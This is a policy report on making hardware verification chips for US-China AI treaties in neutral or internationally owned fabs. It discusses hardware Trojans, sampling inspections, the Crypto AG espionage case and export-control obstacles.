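# Making AI treaty verification chips in neutral countries or under international ownership

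## What is a verification chip, and why does its maker matter?

A verification chip is a computer chip that produces evidence of how a country uses its AI hardware, in a form that a rival country can believe. No treaty relies on one yet. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements, especially between the United States and China, to limit how countries train or deploy AI systems. If compliance depended on small chips in the other side's data centres, both governments would care a great deal about who made them, because a manufacturer can alter a chip in ways that are very hard to detect afterwards. One suggested answer is to make the chips in a neutral or international fab (chip plant), neither of which exists. A neutral fab is defined by its location, in a state that neither Washington nor Beijing can direct, while an international fab is defined by its ownership, either by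 an international organisation or jointly by the members of a treaty.

### Checking an agreement about AI

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process that lets members of an agreement assess each other's compliance. It calls the state being checked the Prover and the state checking it the Verifier. In a deal between rivals, each state would usually be both.

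The rules could take many forms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test future frontier models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying them on a large scale. To check such a rule, the Verifier must establish that the Prover's declarations about its models, data and code are true, and that the Prover is not running anything large that it hasn't declared.

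Satellites and spies can help find undeclared data centres, but they reveal little about what thousands of processors inside a known building are computing. The Prover will not simply hand over its models and code, some of which may be military secrets. These limits are why verification hardware is of interest. Large AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic that AI needs. A trusted chip in or near an accelerator can record the data passing through it. Without revealing that record, the chip can issue a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from a piece of data. The string does not disclose the data, but anyone who later receives the data can use the string to confirm that it is the same.

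In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the Prover's data centre sends out a stream of these commitments. Later the Prover submits the data, encrypted, to a second facility that both sides have inspected. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, run the agreed tests, and release only the result. The scheme depends on the chips that made the commitments being trustworthy. If a secret signal could make one of them commit to false data, the agreed tests would be run on that false data.

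### Where the trusted chip could sit

The obvious place for verification hardware is inside the accelerator, and many accelerators already have some of the features it would need. Secure boot prevents a chip from running system software that lacks an approved signature, and confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows to the other. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions of confidential computing. Baker and colleagues doubt that the present versions would withstand attacks by a determined state, because researchers working alone on small budgets have broken the security features of leading firms, and designers have commercial reasons to put speed first. A flaw in the silicon usually lasts for the life of the chip, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

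A separate device attached to the accelerators avoids much of this, because its designers can build it for security alone and fit it to existing hardware. A network tap copies a random sample of the data that servers exchange, for comparison with the work the Prover has declared. A sensor can log power draw, which gives a rough check on the total amount of computing. The most ambitious device is the guarantee processor from the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal. It would sit with the accelerator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitor the instructions and data going in and out, and produce verifiable reports of what the accelerator had done. In some versions it could also block work that broke the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies the proposal to international security.

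Estimates of how soon such devices could be ready vary widely. Harack and colleagues think that off-chip devices for narrow purposes might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, groups the guarantee processor with other schemes for metering computation at the chip and rates them all as still needing research. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years to get enough of them in place. The gap is partly because a box that logs traffic is much simpler than a processor that mediates everything an accelerator sends and receives. According to Ansari, the published literature has not yet addressed how much that mediation would slow the accelerator down. Quantity is a problem even for the simpler devices, since tight verification might need a tap or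 sensor for every accelerator, which means millions of them.

Trusted chips could also sit in a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The Verifier would use it to re-run random segments of the Prover's declared training and check whether the results roughly match, or to run safety tests on declared models. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the Verifier supplies and secures the machines, while the Prover controls the room around them, limits what data can leave, and supervises the people who go in. Much of the security comes from these physical controls. The Verifier can buy chips from a supplier it trusts, and the Prover can tolerate foreign chips because they can't easily send data out.

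The maker matters most for the attached devices, because millions of them would sit in the Prover's own buildings, close to its secrets, and both governments would have to trust them. They are also the easiest of the three to make outside the main centres of the chip industry, because of how chips are made.

### From a design to a finished chip

A fab is a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make other firms' designs, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates advanced foundry work. A process node is a generation of chip-making technology, named by a length in nanometres, with larger numbers for older and simpler processes. The H100 is made on a node of about four nanometres and has 80 billion transistors. A sensor or a traffic logger can work with far fewer. Harack and colleagues point out that most off-chip functions do not require the most advanced node,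 so many more fabs, in many more countries, could make chips for them.

A chip starts as a logical design, which engineers write in a specialised programming language, often using ready-made blocks bought from other companies. Software then translates the design into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. By this stage, an employee, a block vendor or a corrupted design tool could already have secretly added a function. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting designs from the firms that handle them, notes that design houses may also hire outside contractors to add test circuitry or to turn the netlist into a layout, the exact geometry of every layer. These contractors can also add or move circuits.

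The layout goes to a mask shop, which may belong to the foundry. A mask is a plate with the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a change to it affects every wafer printed with it. In the fab, machines use light to print each mask's pattern on the wafer, then etch, coat and chemically treat the wafer. Repeating these steps for every layer takes several weeks or months. Someone who controls the line could substitute a mask for one batch, or alter the chemical treatment so that certain transistors malfunction even though the pattern looks correct.

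Testing comes next, and then packaging, where workers cut the wafer into individual chips and seal each one in a case with electrical contacts. A dishonest test house could pass chips that should fail. A packaging plant could swap one chip for another, or seal in an extra one. Verification chips carry a further risk at this stage, because each needs a private key to sign its evidence, and manufacturers often load these keys at the factory. Anyone who kept a copy of a chip's key could forge its evidence while the key remained valid, without altering the circuitry.

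A hardware Trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuitry during design or manufacture. It can be as small as a few gates, which in a network tap might stop the logging when a rare pattern appears in the traffic, or leak the signing key a bit at a time. Ordinary factory tests check whether the chip does what its designers intended, and a tap with this Trojan would pass because it still does all of that. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) measured how much room a hostile foundry has to insert Trojans, using more than 60 layouts of three open-source designs and four foundry-level Trojans. Every existing defence left the layouts open to attack, and some made no difference.

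Publishing a chip's design is not enough to show that the chip can be trusted. Outside experts can search open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for flaws, but they are checking design files, not the manufactured chip. A user can check software by computing a fingerprint of the program and comparing it with the published one, but can't check a chip's circuitry this way. The chip can report a fingerprint of its own firmware, but that report is produced by the same circuitry the user is trying to verify.

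The alternative is to inspect the chip itself. For advanced chips, Harack and colleagues know of no technique that can image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip. An inspector can strip a sample down layer by layer under a microscope, but there is no known way to prove that the next chip off the line is identical. Older and simpler chips are easier to inspect, which is another argument for building verification devices on old nodes. How far inspection can go is still an open research question, and whatever it cannot settle depends on trusting the people who ran the production line.

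### Distrust in both directions

A compromised verification chip could help the Prover by falsely reporting compliance during a forbidden training run. It could also help the Verifier spy on the Prover's data centre or shut it down in a crisis. China would have to worry about spying and sabotage if its data centres used American-made chips, and the US would have to worry about false reports if they used Chinese-made ones. In American data centres, these concerns would be reversed. Neither country can therefore solve the problem by offering to make all the chips, however honest its intentions.

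A similar dispute has already arisen over ordinary accelerators. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator that the company had made less powerful for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported. In a typical scheme, the chip signs a reply to a message from a server at a known location, and the response time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued publicly against building in kill switches.

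The bill's sponsors wanted location checks to curb smuggling, but the Chinese regulator took the proposal as a reason to suspect hardware already on sale. A verification chip would be much harder for China to accept than the H20, because the verification chip's whole purpose is to report to a foreign power.

Suspicion also extends to designs. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though anyone could read them. If a check relied on security features inside Huawei's accelerators, the United States would have to trust a company it has treated as a security threat for years.

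### Where neutral production comes from

Each of the main proposals contains part of the neutral-fab idea. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to standardise the guarantee processor and oversee its production, with a representative of each major bloc on site and, where feasible, machines that cannot make any other design without the body's authorisation. Trust in the plant would come from this oversight rather than from its location. If blocs could not cooperate even that far, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could design and make its own processor to the same specification. All signals would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This might raise the overhead from perhaps 5% of the accelerator's cost to 10%, and it would still require an enclosure that both blocs trusted, or several nested enclosures.

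Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties jointly vet the attached devices, scan them, take apart a random sample, and oversee manufacture and assembly. One of their options for securing the whole system is to use a designer and foundry that the Verifier trusts, and they give the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program as an example. Such a foundry is designed to serve one side, so it would reassure an American Verifier but make a Chinese Prover more suspicious.

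Harack and colleagues apply the idea of neutral territory to computing. They propose a neutral data centre, an inspected facility where the tests would run. A third state or an international institution would control it, preferably in a country not strongly aligned with either side. They add that having several such centres in different countries would prevent any one host from extracting concessions by threatening to close its own. For manufacturing, they instead propose cooperative production, in which the rivals build the verification hardware together, for instance at a fab running an older node. They say the prospects for this need research.

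*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single countermeasure protects a chip from design through manufacture. It calls for layered checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips. It also suggests that neutral third-party verification authorities could help overcome the industry's secrecy, which would make the auditor neutral rather than the chipmaker.

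A neutral fab would combine two things Harack and colleagues propose: a neutral host for a data centre and a cooperative production line. Combining them is a natural step, but a bigger one than it looks. Once built, a data centre can run for years on electricity and spare parts, while a fab constantly needs specialised chemicals, components and service visits, many of them from companies that answer to other governments.

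Governments are nowhere near an agreement that would need such a plant. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and other outlets reported. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it in 2025, but neither has the power to inspect anything.

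## What would neutral production protect against?

A hostile government could openly halt production at a verification-chip plant, for example by refusing to supply tools, parts, materials or licences (stoppage). It could also secretly make the chips untrustworthy while production continues (subversion). A neutral location gives some protection against subversion and much less against stoppage.

If chip production stops, everyone will notice, but the chips already in data centres will keep working, and treaty members can use up a stockpile, look for another supplier or treat the refusal as a breach. Subversion does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed, because it casts doubt on all the evidence the altered chips have produced, and the members may never learn when the alterations began. Discovering it would also halt production, since neither side would install more chips from the same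 line. An unproven accusation might have the same effect, and the dispute over Nvidia's H20 showed how easily one can arise.

If the plant were in the United States, American officials could give its managers secret orders, and intelligence officers could approach its staff without leaving the country. China would have the same advantages over a plant on its own territory. Putting the plant in a third country would deny both governments these advantages, but a rival could still withhold the foreign supplies that any chip plant depends on. A neutral plant could be easier to stop this way than an American or Chinese one, because a small host country has fewer ways to retaliate.

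### Who could tamper with the chips

At least five groups could subvert a neutral fab, and its location affects some of them much more than others.

| Who | How they could reach the chips | What a neutral location changes |
|---|---|---|
| The host state | Its laws can compel managers and staff, and its security services control the ground around the plant | The host has less reason to cheat than a rival would, but may still cooperate with one side |
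| The owner | Appoints the managers, approves the designs and decides who may see them | Nothing, unless the host or the treaty forces the owner into the open |
| Staff | Can swap files, masks or chips, or copy signing keys | Fewer of them live under a rival's laws, but bribery and blackmail still work |
| Suppliers of tools and designs | Send software updates, service engineers and ready-made circuit blocks | Very little, since most of the suppliers stay the same |
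| Outside intelligence services | Recruit any of the others, break into the plant's network or intercept shipments | They run more risk abroad than at home |

Putting a plant in a neutral country does not stop a foreign intelligence service from owning it, and a service that owns the plant does not need to break in. Foreign intelligence services owned a leading maker of cipher machines in neutral Switzerland for almost half a century.

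### The Crypto AG case

Crypto AG, which opened in Switzerland in 1952, made machines that scrambled messages so that only the intended recipient could read them. Its founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, had grown rich from a portable machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. He moved to Switzerland because of Sweden's taxes and export restrictions, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. Swedish intelligence had objected to sales to countries such as Indonesia and Egypt.

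By then Hagelin was already cooperating with the Americans. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation based on internal CIA and West German histories, traces the arrangement to a 1951 dinner in Washington. Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to the rest. When electronic circuits began to replace gears in the 1960s, his firm had little experience with electronics. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, designed the logic of the firm's first electronic model so that the output looked random but the NSA could break it.

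In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG in equal shares. Crypto Museum gives the price as 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million, while Miller puts it at about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm helped hide the buyers behind shell companies and shares that named no owner. Siemens, which advised the company on technology, was ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved.

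Customers saw a Swiss firm with good products, and more than 120 countries bought them over the years, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The company sold secure versions to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. An adviser the CIA and BND had placed in the company persuaded the Argentines that their main model was unbreakable, and they kept buying.

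Most employees did not know either, though some came close to finding out. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of Miller's article, describes an engineer who fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The chief executive fired him in 1977, after the NSA complained that Syrian messages had become unreadable. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, tested one model with a colleague and concluded that they could crack its code from 100 characters of scrambled text and the matching original. She later designed an algorithm for a different model that was so strong that the company had to restore the weak one partway through a production run. It sold the 50 strong machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

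The Swiss authorities had several chances to stop the operation. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, starts its account in 1977. That year, the company's former head of research told the federal police that German and American agencies owned the company and were weakening its exports. The army's signals office did not obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the user documentation.

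In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing of the operation, and held him for nine months. After he spoke to the press, the Swiss police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any manipulation. The police ended their investigation in 1995 without establishing who owned the company.

GPDel found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had learned in autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that the company sold weak machines, yet told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. Later, with American consent, the service obtained the technical knowledge to decode messages from the weak machines itself. It did not tell any defence minister until August 2019. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It also found that Swiss law still allowed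 Swiss intelligence to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign service to spy on other states.

The operation continued after the Bühler affair. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately. The BND feared exposure and sold its half of Crypto AG to the CIA for $17 million, which made the CIA the sole owner from 30 June 1994. According to the officials Miller interviewed, the CIA kept the operation running until it sold off the company's assets in 2018. In February 2020, almost 50 years after the purchase, the public learned who had owned the company.

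*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English summary with added detail, names Omnisec as a second Swiss firm that sold weak equipment, as Crypto AG had. According to the Swiss broadcaster SRF, the buyers of Omnisec's insecure devices included Swiss federal agencies, the Swiss intelligence services and the bank UBS.

### What follows for a neutral fab

The case shows that a company can be based in a neutral country for decades while one side controls it, and that the host government may secretly cooperate. The neutral location even helped the deception. GPDel notes that companies in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which makes them useful cover for foreign spies.

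The Crypto AG case is weaker evidence against a plant that a treaty opens to inspection. Crypto AG's customers bought finished machines with secret designs from a company whose owners they could not identify, and they had no inspectors in its factory. A treaty could require the plant to disclose its owners and publish its designs. Publication would have exposed much of the sabotage at Crypto AG, because the weakness was in the algorithms, and the company's own engineers found them suspicious as soon as they looked closely. Publishing the designs would not expose a Trojan that someone added during manufacture.

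The Swiss government's own purchases show how much access matters. Every check that GPDel learned of indicated that Crypto AG had never sold weak devices to Swiss authorities. The committee thought it important that those authorities could examine the devices and even influence their design, which it considered possible only if the supplier developed and made them in Switzerland. It said the supplier should also be demonstrably Swiss-owned. Location alone was not enough, since Swiss agencies bought insecure equipment from Omnisec, which was also Swiss. For a verification chip, the United States and China would both need the kind of access to the plant that the Swiss authorities had to their suppliers.

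The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its ties to the West. Swiss neutrality mostly reassured governments that were less able to check for themselves. A neutral verification chip would have to convince China, which Swiss neutrality did not reassure during the Cold War.

### Two chips instead of a neutral one

In Aarne and Petrie's paired design, each bloc supplies a processor and the device locks if their outputs differ. The processors don't need to come from a neutral plant, because each bloc makes its own at home and trusts that one. A backdoor in one processor is of little use if the other blocks any output that doesn't match its own. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the device, provided they trusted the blocs not to collude. This protects against subversion better than production in a neutral country does, because nobody has to find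 the alteration in the silicon.

The design is vulnerable to deliberate stoppages. If a mismatch locks the device, either bloc could disable the other's accelerators by building a chip that gives a wrong answer at a chosen moment, then blame a fault. Either could also stop supplying its half of the pair. The damage would be smaller if the device only reported on the accelerators and could not block them, because a mismatch would then spoil some evidence without shutting down a data centre.

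Aarne and Petrie set aside the engineering of the paired processors as somewhat complicated. Both blocs would have to trust whatever compares the processors' outputs, so a neutral plant might make only the comparing mechanism while the rivals make the processors. A circuit that checks whether two outputs match should be much simpler than a guarantee processor, and so easier to inspect.

They also consider having each bloc build the protective enclosure for the other's accelerators, so that the builder has an incentive to make it hard to open. They doubt this would work for the processor, because the builder could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to restrict the other bloc's chips.

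### Joint oversight of any plant

Joint oversight is meant to make a fab trustworthy wherever it is located. Aarne and Petrie want cameras, strict access controls and background checks on staff, in addition to resident observers from each bloc and machines locked to the agreed design.

Someone other than the manufacturer would then test every chip, with chips assigned to test facilities at random and shipped in tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would test a small sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, much more rigorously. They would check that the devices disable themselves when someone tries to open them, and image the chips in detail to compare them with the design. Customers would receive random selections of devices, so an attacker who got a bad batch past the inspectors could not steer it to a chosen data centre.

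Aarne and Petrie would make these procedures public. The most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep out independent critics. Aarne and Petrie also want authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the production process and earn rewards for succeeding.

The case for the whole system is that an attacker would have to defeat several largely independent layers of protection, and that even an imperfect version should make the production line a harder target than devices already in use. This is plausible but untested, because nobody has built such a system. The layers may also be less independent than they look. A host government has power over the building, the staff, the roads and the airport, so it could weaken several layers at once or expel the observers.

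Oversight would provide most of the protection against subversion, and the best argument for a neutral host is that it would have less reason to undermine that oversight because it has no stake in the US-China rivalry. A neutral host would also be more practical, since neither the United States nor China is likely to welcome the other's resident observers into its chip plants.

### How many bad chips would a sample catch?

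Suppose that inspectors pick each finished chip with probability *p*, and that an attacker has slipped *n* bad chips into the output. One bad chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − *p*. All of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Aarne and Petrie use this formula, but in a footnote they mislabel it as the probability that no bad chip is sampled. Their example figure of 63% for 1,000 bad devices is the correct probability of sampling at least one.

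Inspectors may pick a bad chip and fail to recognise it. If they recognise only half of the bad chips they examine, the chance of catching any given one falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and *p* in the formula halves.

| Bad chips in the output | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Chance of detection if inspectors recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
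| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The last column assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of detecting each bad chip. If all the bad chips carry the same alteration, the inspectors' method may reveal it either every time or never. If these two outcomes are equally likely, the probability of detection for 1,000 bad chips is half of 63%, or about 32%, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 50%.

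How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. Aarne and Petrie think that breaking rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised devices, while extracting a powerful model might take only one. Checking one in 1,000 chips would therefore be a serious obstacle to hiding a large training run that needed thousands of altered chips. It would be almost useless against an attacker who needed one altered chip in the right place, though random allocation would make it hard to get the chip there.

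Inspectors could sample more chips, but they would need to take about 3% of production, or 30,000 chips out of every million, to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of 100 bad chips. Detailed imaging is expensive enough that Aarne and Petrie suggest doing it on only part of the sample. If inspectors sampled one chip in 1,000 and imaged a tenth of those, their chance of imaging any of 1,000 bad chips would drop to 9.5%.

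### Can inspectors recognise an altered chip?

Published research is more encouraging about finding alterations than about preventing them. In the study of untrusted foundries, existing defences left every layout open to alteration. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested whether they could find alterations by comparing electron-microscope images of real chips with their layouts. One team made 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips, as stand-ins for Trojans, and another team searched for the mismatches and found 37. The three it missed were all on the newest chip, made on a 28-nanometre node. The other chips were made on 40-, 65- and 90-nanometre nodes.

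These results support the use of older nodes for verification chips and suggest that recognising only half of the altered chips is a pessimistic assumption for changes of this kind. They do not cover alterations that leave the visible layout intact. The searchers also had a correct layout to compare with, or knew that any mismatch was planted. A treaty's inspectors would have to establish that the layout itself was faithful to the design both governments had approved. According to Baker and colleagues, checking this by comparing a scan of a chip with its design in a hardware description language is an open research problem. They expect that states could probably get around chip-based verification until researchers make substantial progress on such problems.

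An inspection can also end without an answer, as the Swiss signals office found in 1983. Its engineers had a suspect machine and a specific allegation, and they found a discrepancy, but they could not say whether it was deliberate. A treaty would need a rule for such findings, because a government that had tampered with a chip would call the result a manufacturing fault. The CIA and BND planned for this excuse by requiring that any weakness someone found in a Crypto AG algorithm pass easily for a mistake.

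### Five conditions for a host

A proposed host or plant has to meet five conditions: independence, supply, integrity, capability and durability.

Independence means that neither the United States nor China can direct the plant's operator through law, ownership or private pressure. Crypto AG failed this condition while based in Switzerland, so a host country's foreign policy is not enough to establish independence. The plant's ownership and the host's intelligence ties also matter.

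The supply condition is that neither the United States nor China can halt production alone. A plant that depends on a single American machine or Chinese material fails this condition, even in a neutral country, unless it has a substitute or a large enough stockpile.

Integrity means that inspectors from both sides would detect tampering with a probability high enough to deter it. This depends mostly on the oversight system and on what imaging can reveal. The host's role is to admit the inspectors and not interfere with their work.

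Capability means that the plant can make the chip on a suitable node and in the numbers the treaty requires. Packaging, testing and key loading need the same protection as the production line, so a host with a fab but no trusted packaging plant would only partly meet the condition.

Durability means that the arrangement survives a crisis, such as a war, new sanctions or a change of government in the host country. The plant would have to keep producing replacement chips and admitting both sides' inspectors even while the United States and China were barely talking to each other.

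## Who can stop a chip plant in another country?

The United States could disrupt almost any chip plant outside China by cutting off American tools, parts, software and engineers. China could withhold certain materials, and the Netherlands and Japan could refuse to supply the machines that print circuits. Most of these controls target advanced chips, so a plant in a neutral country making simple security chips would escape many of them. But some US rules cover chips of any generation if the customer is Huawei or the chip will go into a Chinese supercomputer.

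### How US law reaches a foreign plant

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on trade in goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. An item that the rules cover is "subject to the EAR". Whether it needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

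Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, every item of US origin is subject to the regulations (EAR), wherever it is. An etching machine built in California is still subject to the EAR after ten years in a foreign fab, and so are its American spare parts. Foreign-made goods are also covered if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of their value. This de minimis level is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Only parts that would need a licence if shipped from the United States to the same destination count towards the total (Hamamoto 2026, *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*). At the 25% threshold, the rule covers a $20 device containing $6 of such parts (30%) but not one containing $4 (20%).

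A chip with no American parts can still be subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the foreign direct product rules. Each rule has two conditions. The first is met if the chip's maker directly used specified US technology or software, or if an essential machine in the plant was itself a product of such technology. One machine is enough, and test equipment counts. A Dutch or Japanese machine can also count if its manufacturer relied on the specified US technology. The second condition concerns the chip, its buyer or its use, and differs from rule to rule. Few fabs could avoid meeting the first condition, so the second usually determines whether the EAR applies.

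The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive certain items without a US licence. Footnotes beside some names extend this requirement to foreign-made goods. Footnote 1 mainly marks companies related to Huawei, and Footnote 4 marks Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing and advanced computing.

BIS could also put the neutral fab on the list and then refuse licences for its American tools, parts and software. It could do this without advance notice or public comment, under a statute it relied on in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS can also notify a single company that particular foreign-made items fall under the direct product rules and need a licence. An official can do this orally, as long as written notice follows within two working days.

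BIS also restricts some work by "US persons" (including American citizens, permanent residents and companies), even when they handle no American goods. The older restrictions concern weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence. In October 2022 BIS added limits on certain activities as part of its controls on chipmaking in China (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). These limits would not normally apply to work at an older-node plant in a neutral country, but BIS could extend them. The plant's American engineers would then have to stop work or apply for licences.

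### A security chip for a Chinese data centre

Suppose a fab in a third country uses an American etching machine, which cuts patterns into the wafer, to make a security chip on a 65-nanometre node. The chip has no American parts, and the fab ships it to an AI data centre in China. The etching machine is essential equipment and almost certainly a product of the specified US technology, so the chip meets the first part of the test. The outcome depends on the second part of each rule.

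| US direct product rule | What it covers | The 65-nanometre security chip |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | Listed high-performance chips and the computers that use them | Outside, because its performance is far too low |
| Chipmaking equipment | Listed tools bound for China and certain other places | Outside, because it is not a tool |
| National security | Items under national-security controls, bound for China and certain other places | Depends on its encryption functions |
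| Footnote 1 | Any item that a Huawei-related listed company buys, or that goes into its equipment | Inside if the chip goes into a Huawei server |
| Footnote 4 | Any item that a listed computing organisation buys, or that goes into its equipment | Inside if such an organisation runs the data centre |
| Supercomputer | Any item for building, running or maintaining a supercomputer in China | Inside if the data centre counts as a supercomputer |

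The last three rules set no limit on the process node. The Huawei rule has already been applied to ordinary hardware. Hamamoto mentions a $300 million settlement over hard disk drives. The rule would be a serious obstacle for a verification chip, because Huawei is a leading Chinese maker of AI accelerators. A verification device built into a Huawei server would be part of equipment that Huawei produced, even if Huawei never bought the chip.

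The supercomputer rule could matter just as much. US law defines a supercomputer by how much computing power fits in a given space, and a large AI cluster may well qualify. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for items subject to the EAR that are destined for such a machine in China. Monitoring chips are therefore most likely to need a US licence when they are destined for the data centres that treaty members would most want to monitor.

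Chips for American data centres would not face these three obstacles. A neutral plant could therefore supply the United States freely but need Washington's permission to supply China. The United States could solve this by issuing a licence in advance, and a treaty could require it to, but China would have reason to worry that a later administration might revoke the licence.

A verification chip uses cryptography to sign its evidence, so its encryption functions must be checked separately against US export rules. US law places some cryptographic products under national-security controls, with exceptions for many commercial ones. Foreign encryption technology that incorporates certain US encryption technology is subject to the EAR, however small the US share. Publishing the chip's design would help with these controls as well as with trust, because BIS generally does not treat published technology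 as subject to the EAR. However, published encryption software can remain subject to the EAR unless its source code meets further conditions.

Export controls would be a greater obstacle for a chip made on a newer node. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips, broadly those made at 16 nanometres or below, are AI chips for data centres unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer lacks approved or authorised status. The presumption would affect a guarantee processor that needed an advanced node, but not a traffic logger made at 65 nanometres.

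### Dutch and Japanese machines

ASML, a Dutch company, leads the market for lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern on the wafer. Its main competitors are Nikon and Canon of Japan. Most chip plants print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Immersion DUV machines print finer patterns by using a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers generally began to need immersion at about 45 nanometres, so a 65-nanometre plant can use the older "dry" machines.

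Japan added immersion lithography machines and other advanced chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands added the same class of equipment in September 2024. Both controls cover all regions, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to export a listed immersion machine even to a neutral country that sells nothing to China. A plant making chips at 65 or 90 nanometres would be easier to equip because it could avoid these machines, and its chips would also be easier to inspect.

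US law helped bring the Dutch and Japanese controls into line. The EAR sets no minimum US content for certain lithography machines bound for advanced chip production, so a single controlled American component can bring a Dutch machine under US licensing. BIS waives this requirement if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. The December 2024 US rules on chipmaking tools also include exemptions for 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, according to Hamamoto. The allies keep the right to license their own companies' machines, but under the threat that the United States will do it if they don't.

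Some members of Congress want to go further with the MATCH Act, which would restrict China's access to immersion machines and to support for those already delivered. It would also give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, 2026). ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

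The bill is not law, but its prospects improved in early December. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported on 5 December that Congress was trying to add the MATCH Act to the defence bill and vote before the holiday recess.

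The MATCH Act is aimed at China and would not stop a neutral fab from buying a lithography machine. But if it passed, it would set a precedent that matters to such a fab, because Congress would have pressed a foreign company to stop maintaining machines its customers already owned, over the objections of that company's government. A neutral host could not then assume that the Netherlands could protect a service contract.

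### How long could a plant run without its suppliers?

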